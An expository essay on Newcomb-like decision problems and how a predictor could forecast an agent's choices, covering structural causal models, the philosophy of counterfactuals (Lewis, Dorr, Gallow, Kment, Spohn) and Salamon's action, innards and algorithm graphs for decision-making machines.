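# How a predictor could work out what an agent would do: causal graphs of minds and edits to their inputs

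## The predictor's question and the tools for answering it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Some of its problems include a predictor, an idealised being, often called Omega, that forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the agent's situation accordingly. Philosophers call these problems Newcomb-like, meaning that the agent's choice is correlated with some fact it does not physically cause, usually the prediction.

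In several of these problems, Omega needs to know what the agent would do in a situation that may never happen. The problem statements mostly assume Omega has this knowledge without explaining what it consists of. To explain it, we have to represent the agent as a causal graph or a program, choose which part of that representation to change, and specify what stays the same. Different procedures can give different forecasts for the same agent, and can also change which choice a decision theory recommends.

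### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the oldest of these problems, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Omega has already made its forecast and left. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and she knows that Omega is very rarely wrong. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the accuracy at 99%.

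| | Omega forecast one-boxing | Omega forecast two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in either column. Philosophers say that it *dominates*, meaning that it does better whatever is already in the boxes. Yet two-boxers nearly always get $1,000 instead of the million that nearly all one-boxers get.

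### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two theories give different answers in this case. In both, the agent maximises expected utility. She calculates the expected utility of each act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability *if she performs the act*, then adding up the results. The theories differ on what the italicised phrase means.

In evidential decision theory it means ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome is, given the news that she performed the act:

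EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

If a predictor is 99% accurate, learning that an agent one-boxed makes it 99% likely that the opaque box is full, and learning that the agent two-boxed makes it 99% likely that the box is empty.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential agent one-boxes, and by a wide margin. (Omega doesn't need to be anywhere near 99% for this. If it is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, one-boxing has the higher figure as soon as the accuracy passes 50.05%.)

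In causal decision theory, only what the act causes may vary with the act. The prediction has already been made, so its probability must be the same in both calculations. Here p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The gap is $1,000 for every value of p, so the causal agent two-boxes without needing to know p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the idea to a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of the state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do this, that state would obtain." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978. They called the evidential quantity an act's *value*, meaning how welcome the news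 of the act would be, and the causal quantity its *utility*, meaning how well the act promotes the agent's goals.

One-boxers argue that they end up with more money. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before Omega makes its forecast, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational when the time comes. The underlying dispute is about which facts to hold fixed when imagining a different choice, and philosophers have argued about that since 1969.

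### Three problems about situations that may not occur

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent actually faces the boxes, so Omega only has to predict something that will happen. Omega has to do more in the next three problems.

In the **transparent Newcomb problem**, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see inside both boxes. Omega puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind *upon seeing both boxes full*. If Omega predicts that she would take both, it leaves the second box empty, so she never sees the two full boxes that the prediction was about.

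An agent who sees two full boxes gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. She already knows what the boxes contain, so she should take both under either evidential or causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should take one, because agents who would do so almost always find the million in the box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that one-boxers mostly end up richer but still holds that two-boxing is the rational choice, since it guarantees the agent $1,000 more than she would get by taking one box.

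In **Parfit's hitchhiker**, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing further by paying, so neither a causal agent nor an evidential one pays. An agent who knows she wouldn't pay can't honestly promise to, so the driver leaves her in the desert. (Academian's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes another version by Yudkowsky, in which the fare is $100 and the driver says "You're lying" before driving off.) The driver has to judge what the agent would do in the city, even though an agent who wouldn't pay doesn't get there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent Newcomb problem in a different setting, where the rescue corresponds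 to the full box and the fare to the $1,000 left behind.

**Counterfactual mugging** is a problem from Nesov (2009). Omega, who is known to be honest, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which fell tails, and asks her for $100. It says that if the coin had fallen heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would have handed over $100 after tails. She will never meet Omega again.

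Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying the $100 gains the agent nothing once the toss has happened. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory as refusing and agents that follow *updateless* decision theory as paying. An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before it observed the result.

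If the coin lands heads, Omega has to work out how the agent would have answered the request that Omega makes only on tails. Nesov assumes that Omega "can compute the counterfactual truth" but doesn't say how.

### Structural causal models

The standard tool for questions of this kind is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the systems of equations used in mid-twentieth-century econometrics.

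Ann looks at the sky before leaving home and takes an umbrella if rain is coming. When she is in a hurry, she forgets to look and doesn't take one. It rains on 30% of days, and she is in a hurry on 20% of days, whatever the weather. *Rain* and *hurry* are the background variables, which means the model gives their probabilities but doesn't include their causes. Each other variable has an equation.

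- umbrella = rain and no hurry
- wet = rain and no umbrella

In a causal graph, each variable has an arrow coming into it from every variable on the right side of its equation. Here, arrows run from rain and hurry to umbrella, and from rain and umbrella to wet. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the others.

An intervention sets a variable to a value and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the notation, do(umbrella = no) means: delete the equation for umbrella, write "umbrella = no" in its place, and leave the other equation alone. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines a counterfactual by means of this operation. The value that Y would have had, had X been x, in background circumstances u, is the value of Y that solves the altered set of equations in those same circumstances. When one knows something about what actually happened, the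 calculation takes three steps:

1. Infer the background facts from the evidence (Pearl calls this abduction).
2. Edit the model by replacing the equation for X with X = x (action).
3. Recompute the remaining variables (prediction).

Now take three questions about Ann going without an umbrella.

| Question | Method | Chance that Ann gets wet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann left without an umbrella. Did she get wet? | Condition on umbrella = no | about 8% |
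| Someone hides Ann's umbrella tomorrow. Will she get wet? | Intervene: do(umbrella = no) | 30% |
| Ann carried an umbrella today. Would she have got wet without it? | Infer, edit, recompute | 100% |

The 8% is low because the sky is clear on most days when Ann leaves the umbrella at home, so its absence is good evidence of a dry day. She goes without it on 76% of days, and only 6 of those 76 percentage points are rainy days when she was in a hurry. If someone hides the umbrella, its absence no longer depends on the weather, so the chance of a soaking is the chance of rain. For the last question, the predictor can infer from Ann carrying the umbrella that rain was coming and that she wasn't in a hurry. If it keeps both facts, takes the umbrella away and recomputes, it finds that she is certain to get wet.

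Using the first figure to decide whether to carry an umbrella would be a mistake. Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* lists similar mistakes, such as avoiding the doctor to make serious illness less probable and tampering with barometers to prevent storms. The same difference appears in ordinary language. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". On Pearl's account, someone assessing the first sentence adds the news that Oswald didn't do it to what they already know, including that Kennedy died. To assess the second, they change the model and rerun it without assuming that Kennedy died.

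Structural models also give a definite answer to an old problem about counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the problem to Nelson Goodman, who asked in 1947 which facts carry over into the imagined case. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that there was oxygen and that the match was dry. We can't assume every actual fact, since one of those is that the match did not light. In a structural model, the rule is to keep the background values and every equation except the one replaced. But the answer depends on the model, and somebody has to choose its variables and arrows. People are unlikely to disagree about those choices for Ann's umbrella, but they are more likely to disagree about them for a graph of somebody's mind.

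### Newcomb's problem as a causal graph

Suppose the agent's disposition to one-box or two-box causes both her act and, through whatever Omega examined, the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box. The act and the box's contents together determine the payoff.

Conditioning on one-boxing leaves every arrow in place and treats the act as evidence of a one-boxing disposition, and therefore of a prediction of one-boxing and a full box. This is how the evidential agent gets 99%. Intervening with do(one-box) cuts the arrow from disposition to act, so the act is no longer evidence about the disposition, and the chance of a full box stays at p.

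*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an experiment that would measure the causal quantities. The experimenter finds agents who are similar to the decision-maker and face the same problem, assigns each of them an act at random, and records the payoffs. The experimenter has to stand outside the system, so that Omega could not have foreseen the assignment and filled the boxes to match. Two-boxers would then do $1,000 better on average. The experiment also shows how far the causal agent's supposition is from her actual circumstances, in which nobody overrides her and Omega has foreseen what she will do. The two camps disagree about whether that difference is a fault in the supposition.

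Conditioning doesn't work for acts the agent is certain she won't take. If she is certain that she will one-box, for example, then two-boxing has probability zero, and a probability conditional on it is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares note, following Wolfgang Spohn, that sufficiently extreme prior beliefs about her own act can make an evidential agent do anything. Intervention avoids this problem because the new equation can give the variable a value it didn't actually have.

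One could also intervene further back in the graph, on the agent's disposition. That would change both the act and the prediction, so one-boxing would be the better choice. The advice therefore depends on which variable one sets, even if everyone agrees on the graph.

### Omega's question and the agent's question

So far two different suppositions have been in play, and much confusion comes from running them together.

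Omega supposes that the agent is in a particular situation, such as seeing two full boxes, and works out what she would do. The agent instead supposes that she acts in a particular way, such as taking both boxes, and works out what the rest of the world would be like, including what the boxes would contain.

| Problem | What Omega works out | What the agent asks herself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb | Which boxes will she take? | If I took both, would the opaque box be empty? |
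| Transparent Newcomb | Which boxes would she take if she saw the million? | I can see the million. If I took both, would it still have been there? |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Would she pay once she was safe? | I am safe. If I refused, would the driver still have brought me? |
| Counterfactual mugging, on tails | Nothing further: it asks for the $100 | If I refused, would Omega have paid me nothing on heads? |
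| Counterfactual mugging, on heads | Would she have paid on tails? | Nothing: she has no decision to make |

An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. When a committed causal decision theorist faces the original problem, Omega follows her reasoning, sees that it ends in two-boxing, and leaves the opaque box empty. Omega doesn't need to judge whether her reasoning is good. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could agree on every step of the prediction.

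Conversely, the agent may know everything about Omega's method, including that it ran a perfect copy of her, and still wonder whether to reason "if I took both, the copy would have taken both" or "the copy has finished, and nothing I do can alter it". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios that an agent builds while deliberating to notes on scratch paper. When she changes a variable in her model of the world to compare options, the thing it stands for doesn't change. Omega's model of the agent is separate from her own model, and it can be accurate or inaccurate in the ordinary sense, which can be tested by putting her in the situation and seeing what she does.

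That check is possible only if the situation occurs. In the transparent problem, an agent whom Omega expects to two-box finds an empty box, so nobody sees what she would have done with a full one. We therefore need some other account of what would make the forecast correct.

### Policies, input edits and internal edits

Such an account can start with a *policy*, which maps each observation an agent might make to the action she would take. In transparent Newcomb, she can see either a full box or an empty one and has two possible actions in each case, so there are four policies. Their average payoffs with a 99% accurate predictor are as follows.

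| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

Almost all of the money depends on the first column, which is also the only part of the policy that Omega consults. If a predictor instead tries to forecast what the agent in the bottom row will actually do, and fills the box based on that forecast, it will always be wrong. If it forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and she takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and she takes one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore draw separate graphs for a predictor that forecasts the agent's decision and for one that forecasts her decision rule.

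A policy specifies what the agent does on each input, including inputs she never receives. If the agent is a function written out as a table, Omega can look up the entry. A physical agent has no such table, so Omega has to use a model of her workings to find out what she would do on inputs she doesn't receive. This requires changing something in the model, and Omega can make the change in more than one place.

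An *input edit* changes the signals that reach the agent and leaves her internal workings alone. An *internal edit* changes a variable inside her, such as a belief, and cuts it off from the signals that normally set it. Both are interventions in Pearl's sense, on different variables, and they can produce different forecasts.

Suppose that in the counterfactual mugging the coin has fallen heads, and Omega wants to know whether the agent would have paid on tails. What she hears affects her belief about the coin and her memory of being asked for money. She hands over $100 if she both believes that the coin fell tails and remembers Omega's request. With an input edit, Omega feeds its model of her the words it would have spoken after tails. The model then believes the coin fell tails and remembers the request, so it pays, and the real agent receives $10,000. With an internal edit, Omega sets the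 model's belief to "tails" but leaves the signals unchanged. The model has no memory of a request, so it keeps its money, and the real agent receives nothing.

Editing inputs also has a drawback, because Omega must decide how much of the input to change. If the agent saw the coin land heads and Omega changes only its own words, she will hear one thing after seeing another, and she may refuse out of suspicion. Omega would also have to change what she saw, and perhaps other things she could have noticed.

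A commenter under Nesov's post proposed a case that depends on this point. A second predictor, No-mega, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request, and it predicts how the agent would have acted if she had never met No-mega. Another commenter answered that he would get the money if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega, but not if it predicted what he would do without knowing.

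## What to hold fixed when a choice is varied, from 1969 onwards

In *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947), Goodman showed that a careless choice of background facts leads to absurd results, even when all the facts are true. His example is a dry match that was not struck and did not light. If we hold fixed the match's dryness and the presence of oxygen, the laws of nature imply that striking the match would have lit it. If we instead hold fixed the oxygen and the fact that the match did not light, the same laws imply that the match would not have been dry if it had been struck.

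Goodman considered restricting the background to facts that are *cotenable* with the supposition, meaning roughly that they would still have been true if the supposition had been true. He saw that this is circular, because we would already have to know which counterfactuals are true to find out whether a given one is.

Newcomb's problem also requires a choice about what to hold fixed. Suppose an agent takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. The box was empty and Omega's forecast was correct, but we can't hold both facts fixed when we ask what she would have got by taking only the opaque box. If we keep the box empty, she would have got nothing and Omega would have been wrong. If we keep the forecast correct, she would have got $1,000,000.

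### Two readings of "if I took one box"

Nozick leaned towards two-boxing, partly because it dominates. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* reconstructs another argument from Nozick's paper. If the agent could see inside the opaque box, she would do better by taking both boxes, whether she saw a million or nothing. So she already knows what a better-informed version of herself would choose, and it seems odd for her to choose anything else.

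Written out, the causal rule in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) is

EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ outcome) × U(outcome)

where "a □→ outcome" abbreviates "if she did a, that outcome would follow". The rule gives no advice until someone says which of these conditionals are true, and ordinary speakers use them in more than one way. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, adapts an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A woman stands on a high roof with no safety net below. A friend remarks that if she jumped, she would die. She replies that she isn't suicidal, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks seem right. The friend keeps the missing net fixed, and she keeps her wish to live. Her conditional *backtracks*, because it lets an earlier fact differ in order to explain how the jump came about.

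David Lewis, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), excluded backtracking from the standard reading of counterfactuals. To evaluate "if she had done a", we keep history as it was until shortly before the act. We then allow a "small miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, probably in her brain, that leads her to do a. After that, events follow the actual laws. Omega either filled the box yesterday or left it empty, so on this reading its contents are the same whichever act she performs.

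Terence Horgan argued for the other reading in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981). He agreed that Lewis had described a legitimate way of using counterfactuals, but thought it was the wrong one for this decision. The agent is almost certain that Omega has predicted her act correctly, so when she imagines one-boxing, she should also imagine that Omega predicted it, even if yesterday's events might then have to differ.

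| Reading | What stays fixed | Chance of a full box if she takes one | Chance of a full box if she takes both | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis | What Omega put in the box | p | p | Both, by $1,000 |
| Horgan | Omega's accuracy | 99% | 1% | One, by $979,000 |

Gibbard and Harper's rule produces both rows. Horgan reaches the evidential agent's answer without defining utility by conditional probabilities. But a two-boxer can object that Horgan's reason for preferring the backtracking reading, that Omega has very probably predicted correctly, just repeats the evidential argument. Lewis's side has a similar problem, since its reason for holding the box's contents fixed is that the act doesn't cause them. By 1985 Horgan was calling the dispute a stalemate.

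Lewis's miracle comes *shortly before* the act. Philosophers call the gap a ramp. It lets a different choice develop smoothly, so the agent's arm doesn't have to change course in mid-air. A forecast made yesterday comes well before the ramp. But if Omega scanned the agent's brain half a second before she reached for the boxes, the ramp might begin before the scan, and then even Lewis's reading might let the forecast vary with the choice.

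### The difficulty from determinism

Suppose the laws are deterministic, so that the early state of the universe and the laws together settle everything that happens. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, uses the example of a reader who could have blinked once more than she did. It's natural to accept all of these claims:

- If she had blinked, the laws of nature would still have held.
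- If she had blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
- Whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true.

If determinism is true, the laws and the distant past entail that she did not blink. So the three claims imply that if she had blinked, she would not have blinked. We have to reject at least one of them, unless we accept that suppositions about different choices are absurd in a deterministic world. Lewis rejects the claim about laws.

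Dorr gives up the claim that the past would have been exactly the same. He thinks that if the reader had blinked, the universe would have been different all the way back, but only in microscopic respects. Lewis had doubted that any lawful history is like that, because there are "altogether too many opportunities for little differences to give rise to bigger differences". Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, later states depend continuously on earlier ones. So for any finite stretch of history and any margin of error, some change to the initial state is small enough to keep the altered history within that margin throughout. At the end of the stretch, the sensitivity that worried Lewis turns an undetectable difference into a noticeable one. Dorr expects that for every number on a roulette wheel, there is a lawful history that closely matches ours until the wheel spins and then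 produces that number. He expects the same to hold for the different ways someone's neurons could fire.

(This doesn't work for every supposition. No big comet was close enough to hit Washington yesterday, so a lawful history in which one did would have to differ from ours for weeks or years, at least out in space.)

These points make Dorr's position possible, but he prefers it because of an example. Frank is a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L, a true deterministic law. At one debate, nobody put a glass of water on his lectern. On Lewis's view, if somebody had, L would have been violated and Frank's life's work would have been a mistake, which is hard to believe. Dorr also supplies the best candidate for an equally odd result on his own view. Lavinia has built her career on the claim that the complete state of the early universe, together with L, implies that there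 is no glass on this lectern during this debate. On Dorr's view, if somebody had put one there, she would have been wrong. Dorr accepts this result, since she chose to devote her career to a claim about a lectern. He thinks the comparison favours keeping the laws, because laws are simple enough for people to care about and the relevant facts about the early universe are not.

The example also causes trouble for causal decision theory. Frank's opponent Nancy has spent her career denying L, and Frank now convinces her that L is true. She badly wants not to have wasted her career. On Lewis's reading, L would have been false if she had done anything other than what she actually does, so the most attractive option is always the one she thinks she is least likely to choose. As soon as she leans towards one option, another looks better, so she can't settle on anything.

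The disagreement between Lewis and Dorr makes little difference to Newcomb's problem, however. Where possible, Dorr lets only microscopic facts about the past vary, and whether a box contains a million dollars is not a microscopic fact. So with an ordinary predictor that is right 99% of the time, his reading seems to favour two-boxing, as Lewis's does.

### Gallow's two bets

Gallow argues that Lewis and Dorr both have to give bad advice about some bets he adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In these cases, an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic must choose between two bets on whether some condition holds.

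| | Condition holds | Condition fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

In *Betting on a miracle*, the condition is that nothing ever violates the laws of nature. In *Betting on the past*, it is that the universe began in a particular state c. In both cases the agent is certain that the condition holds, so she should obviously take bet A.

In the bet on a miracle, Gibbard and Harper's rule with Lewis's reading favours B by $1, whichever option the agent in fact takes. If she takes A, she gets $10, but if she had taken B, there would have been a miracle and she would have got $11. If she takes B, she gets $1, but if she had taken A, there would have been a miracle and she would have got nothing. Dorr's reading avoids this result but leads to the same bad choice in the bet on the past, since on his view the initial state would have been different if she had chosen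 differently. Dorr replies that such decisions are too outlandish for our judgements about them to count for much. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, says that they aren't genuine decisions.

Gallow prefers to hold both the laws and the past fixed. He evaluates a counterfactual by intervening on the choice in a causal model of the situation, so that only the effects of the choice can change. In his model of the bet on a miracle, the choice and whether there is a miracle each affect the winnings, but neither affects the other. Setting the choice to B therefore leaves "no miracle" in place, and B pays $1. A second model, which replaces the miracle variable with the initial state, gives the right answer about the past.

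Gallow justifies leaving out an arrow from choice to miracle by requiring a causal equation to hold when the agent makes the same choice in slightly different ways, as well as when she makes a different choice. On Lewis's account, even taking bet A slightly differently would need a miracle, so whether there is a miracle doesn't depend on which bet she takes.

Gallow accepts that the laws would have been the same if she had chosen differently, and that the initial state would have been the same, but he argues that we have no grounds for combining the two claims. He allows variables into the same model only if every combination of their values is possible. He has a separate reason for this rule, which is to stop us from treating playing poker as a cause of playing cards. A model that contained the choice, the miracle and the initial state would break the rule, because "no miracle" and "initial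 state c" together imply that she takes the bet she actually takes. So there is a correct model for each claim but none for the combination, and Gallow's theory doesn't make the combination true or false.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), raises eleven objections, and one of them goes straight to this gap. Suppose someone offers the agent a deal that pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs her $1 if there is one. Gallow tells her to accept. He also tells her to accept a second deal, which pays $1 if the initial state was c and costs $1 if it wasn't. Now someone combines the deals into one. Gallow's theory has no model for the combined deal and so gives no advice about it, although it comes to the same thing as accepting the other two. (Schwarz's payoffs for the combined deal are $2, $1 and $0, which isn't quite the sum of the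 separate ones. It should be $2, nothing, or a loss of $2. The objection survives the correction.)

Another of Schwarz's cases, if it works, is more damaging to Gallow's criteria, because they give a wrong answer in it and no answer in the combined deal. Suppose the true laws have a general form with one adjustable number, which could have been 0 or 1 and is actually 1. We can include variables for the initial state, the agent's choice, and whether unviolated laws of this general form hold. All combinations of their values are possible, since changing the number would change what the agent does. Suppose she declines to bet that some well-documented event never happened. If we intervene to make her bet while keeping the initial state and the general form of the laws, the number must have been 0. In Schwarz's story, history then runs differently and the event never occurs, so Gallow's criteria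 imply that she would have won the bet.

Gallow says there may be limits on which variables are natural enough to appear in causal models, and such a limit might exclude this one. But he would need to state a limit that still allows "whether there is a miracle", which is itself a strange variable for a causal model.

### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment also thinks we should hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't cause, and he supports this with an example from Dorothy Edgington. Someone declines to buy lottery ticket 17, and then 17 wins. If she had bought the ticket, she would have won, because buying a ticket doesn't affect the draw. But if the company had used a different machine for the draw, 17 might not have come up. We hold the result fixed in the first case but not in the second, because the choice of machine is one of its causes. This gives Goodman a rule for choosing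 background facts, but using it requires knowing what causes what.

Kment and Lewis disagree about options that the unaffected facts rule out. Lewis looks for the nearest possible case, which requires changing one of those facts. Kment thinks a rational agent who is certain of a fact, and certain that her decision doesn't affect it, should remain certain of it whichever option she supposes she takes. She should assess each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave it open.

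Kment tests this with another of Ahmed's bets. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together guarantee that the agent won't raise her arm. She is certain that determinism is true. Raising her arm pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it's false. Keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it's false. Raising it is $9 better in either case, and she can't affect P, so by the dominance argument she should raise it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, while if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Kment concludes that she should keep it down, and that the dominance argument for two-boxing can't be right in general either.

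In Newcomb's problem, the choice his theory recommends depends on what the agent believes about determinism. Suppose she thinks that the box is equally likely to be full or empty and that Omega is 99% accurate.

- If she is certain that the past and the laws determine her act, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in evidential decision theory.
- If she is certain that they don't, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, as in causal decision theory.
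- If she is unsure, each option's value is a weighted average of its values in the other two cases.

The average heavily favours one-boxing, because the evidential calculation puts one-boxing ahead by $979,000 and the causal calculation puts two-boxing ahead by only $1,000. If she considers herself equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not determinism is true, then by Kment's formula she should one-box once her credence in determinism passes about 0.2%. Few people could honestly claim to be more than about 99.8% confident that determinism is false.

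Kment discusses the objection that the value of an act can jump suddenly. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of her acts a 99% chance but doesn't guarantee it. She should two-box, and she still should if the figure is 99.9% or 99.99%. But when she becomes certain that the past guarantees her act, the value of one-boxing jumps from $500,000 to $990,000. Kment replies that what she can infer from assuming that one-boxing is possible changes just as abruptly. While both acts remain possible, that assumption gives her no information about the box. Once she is certain of determinism, one-boxing is possible only if she is going to do it, so the same assumption makes a full box 99% likely. This explains the jump, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the difference between 99.99% and certainty shouldn't be worth half a million dollars, and who therefore doubts that options should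 be assessed this way.

### Choosing the graph

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that evidential and causal decision theorists can use the same rule for choosing, which is to maximise expected utility conditional on an event. The evidential agent conditions on *taking one box*, while the causal agent conditions on *taking one box as the result of an intervention*, where her will acts from outside the system and overrides the usual causes of her behaviour. The two kinds of conditioning give the familiar evidential and causal answers when applied to the graph from the previous section.

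On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the agent's choice is in fact an intervention. Two-boxers then have to explain Omega's record, which comes from predicting people who also deliberated and felt free to choose. If those people's choices had regularly departed from their dispositions, Omega could hardly have been right 99% of the time by examining those dispositions. A two-boxer can answer that she is supposing an intervention to isolate what her act causes, and needn't believe that one occurs.

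Wolfgang Spohn had defended two-boxing for decades before he changed his mind in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012). He kept causal decision theory and added a variable for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead her to act. This variable causes both the act and the prediction. If she evaluates her options by intervening on it, she cuts the arrows into it, as causal decision theory requires. Her chance of the million is then 99% if she settles on one box and 1% if she settles on both, so she takes one box.

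Spohn changes the graph but keeps the causal decision rule, and he acknowledges this in his paper's subtitle, which is about why *causal* decision theorists should one-box. If Meek and Glymour are right, this is a weak objection to his argument, because the case for two-boxing also depends on a choice of graph and of where to intervene. A critic has to show that Spohn's graph misdescribes the agent's choice.

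One possible mistake concerns time. Omega made its forecast yesterday, and the agent is deliberating today. If "decision" means the conclusion she reaches today, it can't cause the forecast unless causes can come after their effects. So Spohn's variable has to include some state she was in yesterday that led to both the forecast and today's conclusion. But two-boxers already agree that it would have been good to be in a one-boxing state yesterday, and they say it's now too late to do anything about it.

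Spohn's argument also works only if the agent's act simply follows from her decision, so that she can't decide to take one box and then take both. The graph has separate variables for the decision and the act, so we can calculate what she would get if she could. Her expected payoff would be 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than if she took only the one box. Ruling this out is reasonable for an agent whose act is fixed by the state Omega examined, but less so for someone who can reconsider at the last moment. Still, if Omega has been right 99% of the time, it can't have met many people who changed their minds unpredictably.

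MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment in which randomly assigned acts leave two-boxers $1,000 ahead. Another experiment could assign *decisions* at random the day before the agents act, let Omega examine the agents afterwards, and find one-boxers $979,000 ahead. Spohn and his critics would agree about the result of each experiment. They disagree about which one is more like what an agent does when she makes up her mind, so neither experiment resolves their dispute.

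## Three places to intervene on an agent, 2009

Spohn moved the intervention from the agent's act to the state of mind behind it. Three years earlier, Anna Salamon had compared a similar approach with two alternatives in a series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. She wanted to know how to build a machine that chooses by predicting what would happen if it took each of its options.

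Such a machine is a physical system, and its state and surroundings determine what it will do. To evaluate an option it won't take, it therefore has to alter its model of the world. In Salamon's view, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which alteration to make. Two-boxing pays more if we change only what the agent's hand does after Omega has gone, but one-boxing pays more if we change her brain before Omega scans it.

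*Decision theory* (Salamon, 2009) describes three causal graphs that the machine could use. With each of them it intervenes on a different variable.

In the *action graph*, the machine sets its own act, and the act's only arrow goes to the payoff. Omega's prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, which also affect the payoff. No arrow connects the act and the prediction.

In the *innards graph*, the agent sets its innards, Salamon's word for the physical circuitry between a machine's senses and its actions. One arrow runs from the innards to the act, and another runs to the prediction because Omega scans the circuitry.

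In the *algorithm graph*, the machine sets the output of an abstract computation, and its own deliberation is one instance of that computation. Arrows run from this output to the machine's act, to any accurate prediction of that act, and to the acts of similar machines in similar circumstances.

A reader asked Salamon why the variables the machines set had no causes in her diagrams. She answered that the surgery would cut the arrows from those causes anyway. So each machine, given what it already knows, must treat the variable it sets as uncorrelated with everything except that variable's effects.

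| Variable the machine sets | What it must treat as independent of that variable |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Omega's prediction, and anything else the act doesn't cause |
| Innards | Anything the circuitry doesn't physically affect, such as another machine's circuitry |
| Algorithm output | Anything with no arrow from the output (similar algorithms may or may not have one, depending on the machine's design) |

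### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

On the action graph, the machine must use the same probability of a full box for both options. If it expects to take both boxes and trusts Omega's record, that probability is 1%, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If it instead goes by earlier games, in which perhaps half the boxes were full, it would expect $501,000 from taking both boxes but would nearly always get $1,000. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, counts this as a fault in the surgery, because it produces a bad forecast as well as what he considers a bad choice. A causal decision theorist can correct the forecast by using 1%, but will still take both boxes.

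On the innards graph, the prediction varies with the circuitry, so the machine calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and it one-boxes. But it can't rebuild its circuitry in front of the boxes, and Omega has already scanned it. Salamon puts "choose" in quotation marks when she writes that such machines choose their innards. A two-boxer can object, as she could to Spohn, that it's now too late to change the prediction.

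On the algorithm graph, we have to decide where Omega's 1% of errors comes from, because a perfect copy of the computation would never give a different answer. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. If the prediction matches the output 99% of the time, the values are again $990,000 and $11,000. (He calls his reasons for this arrow "somewhat ad-hoc", and doubts that causal graphs are well suited to representing uncertainty about related mathematical facts.)

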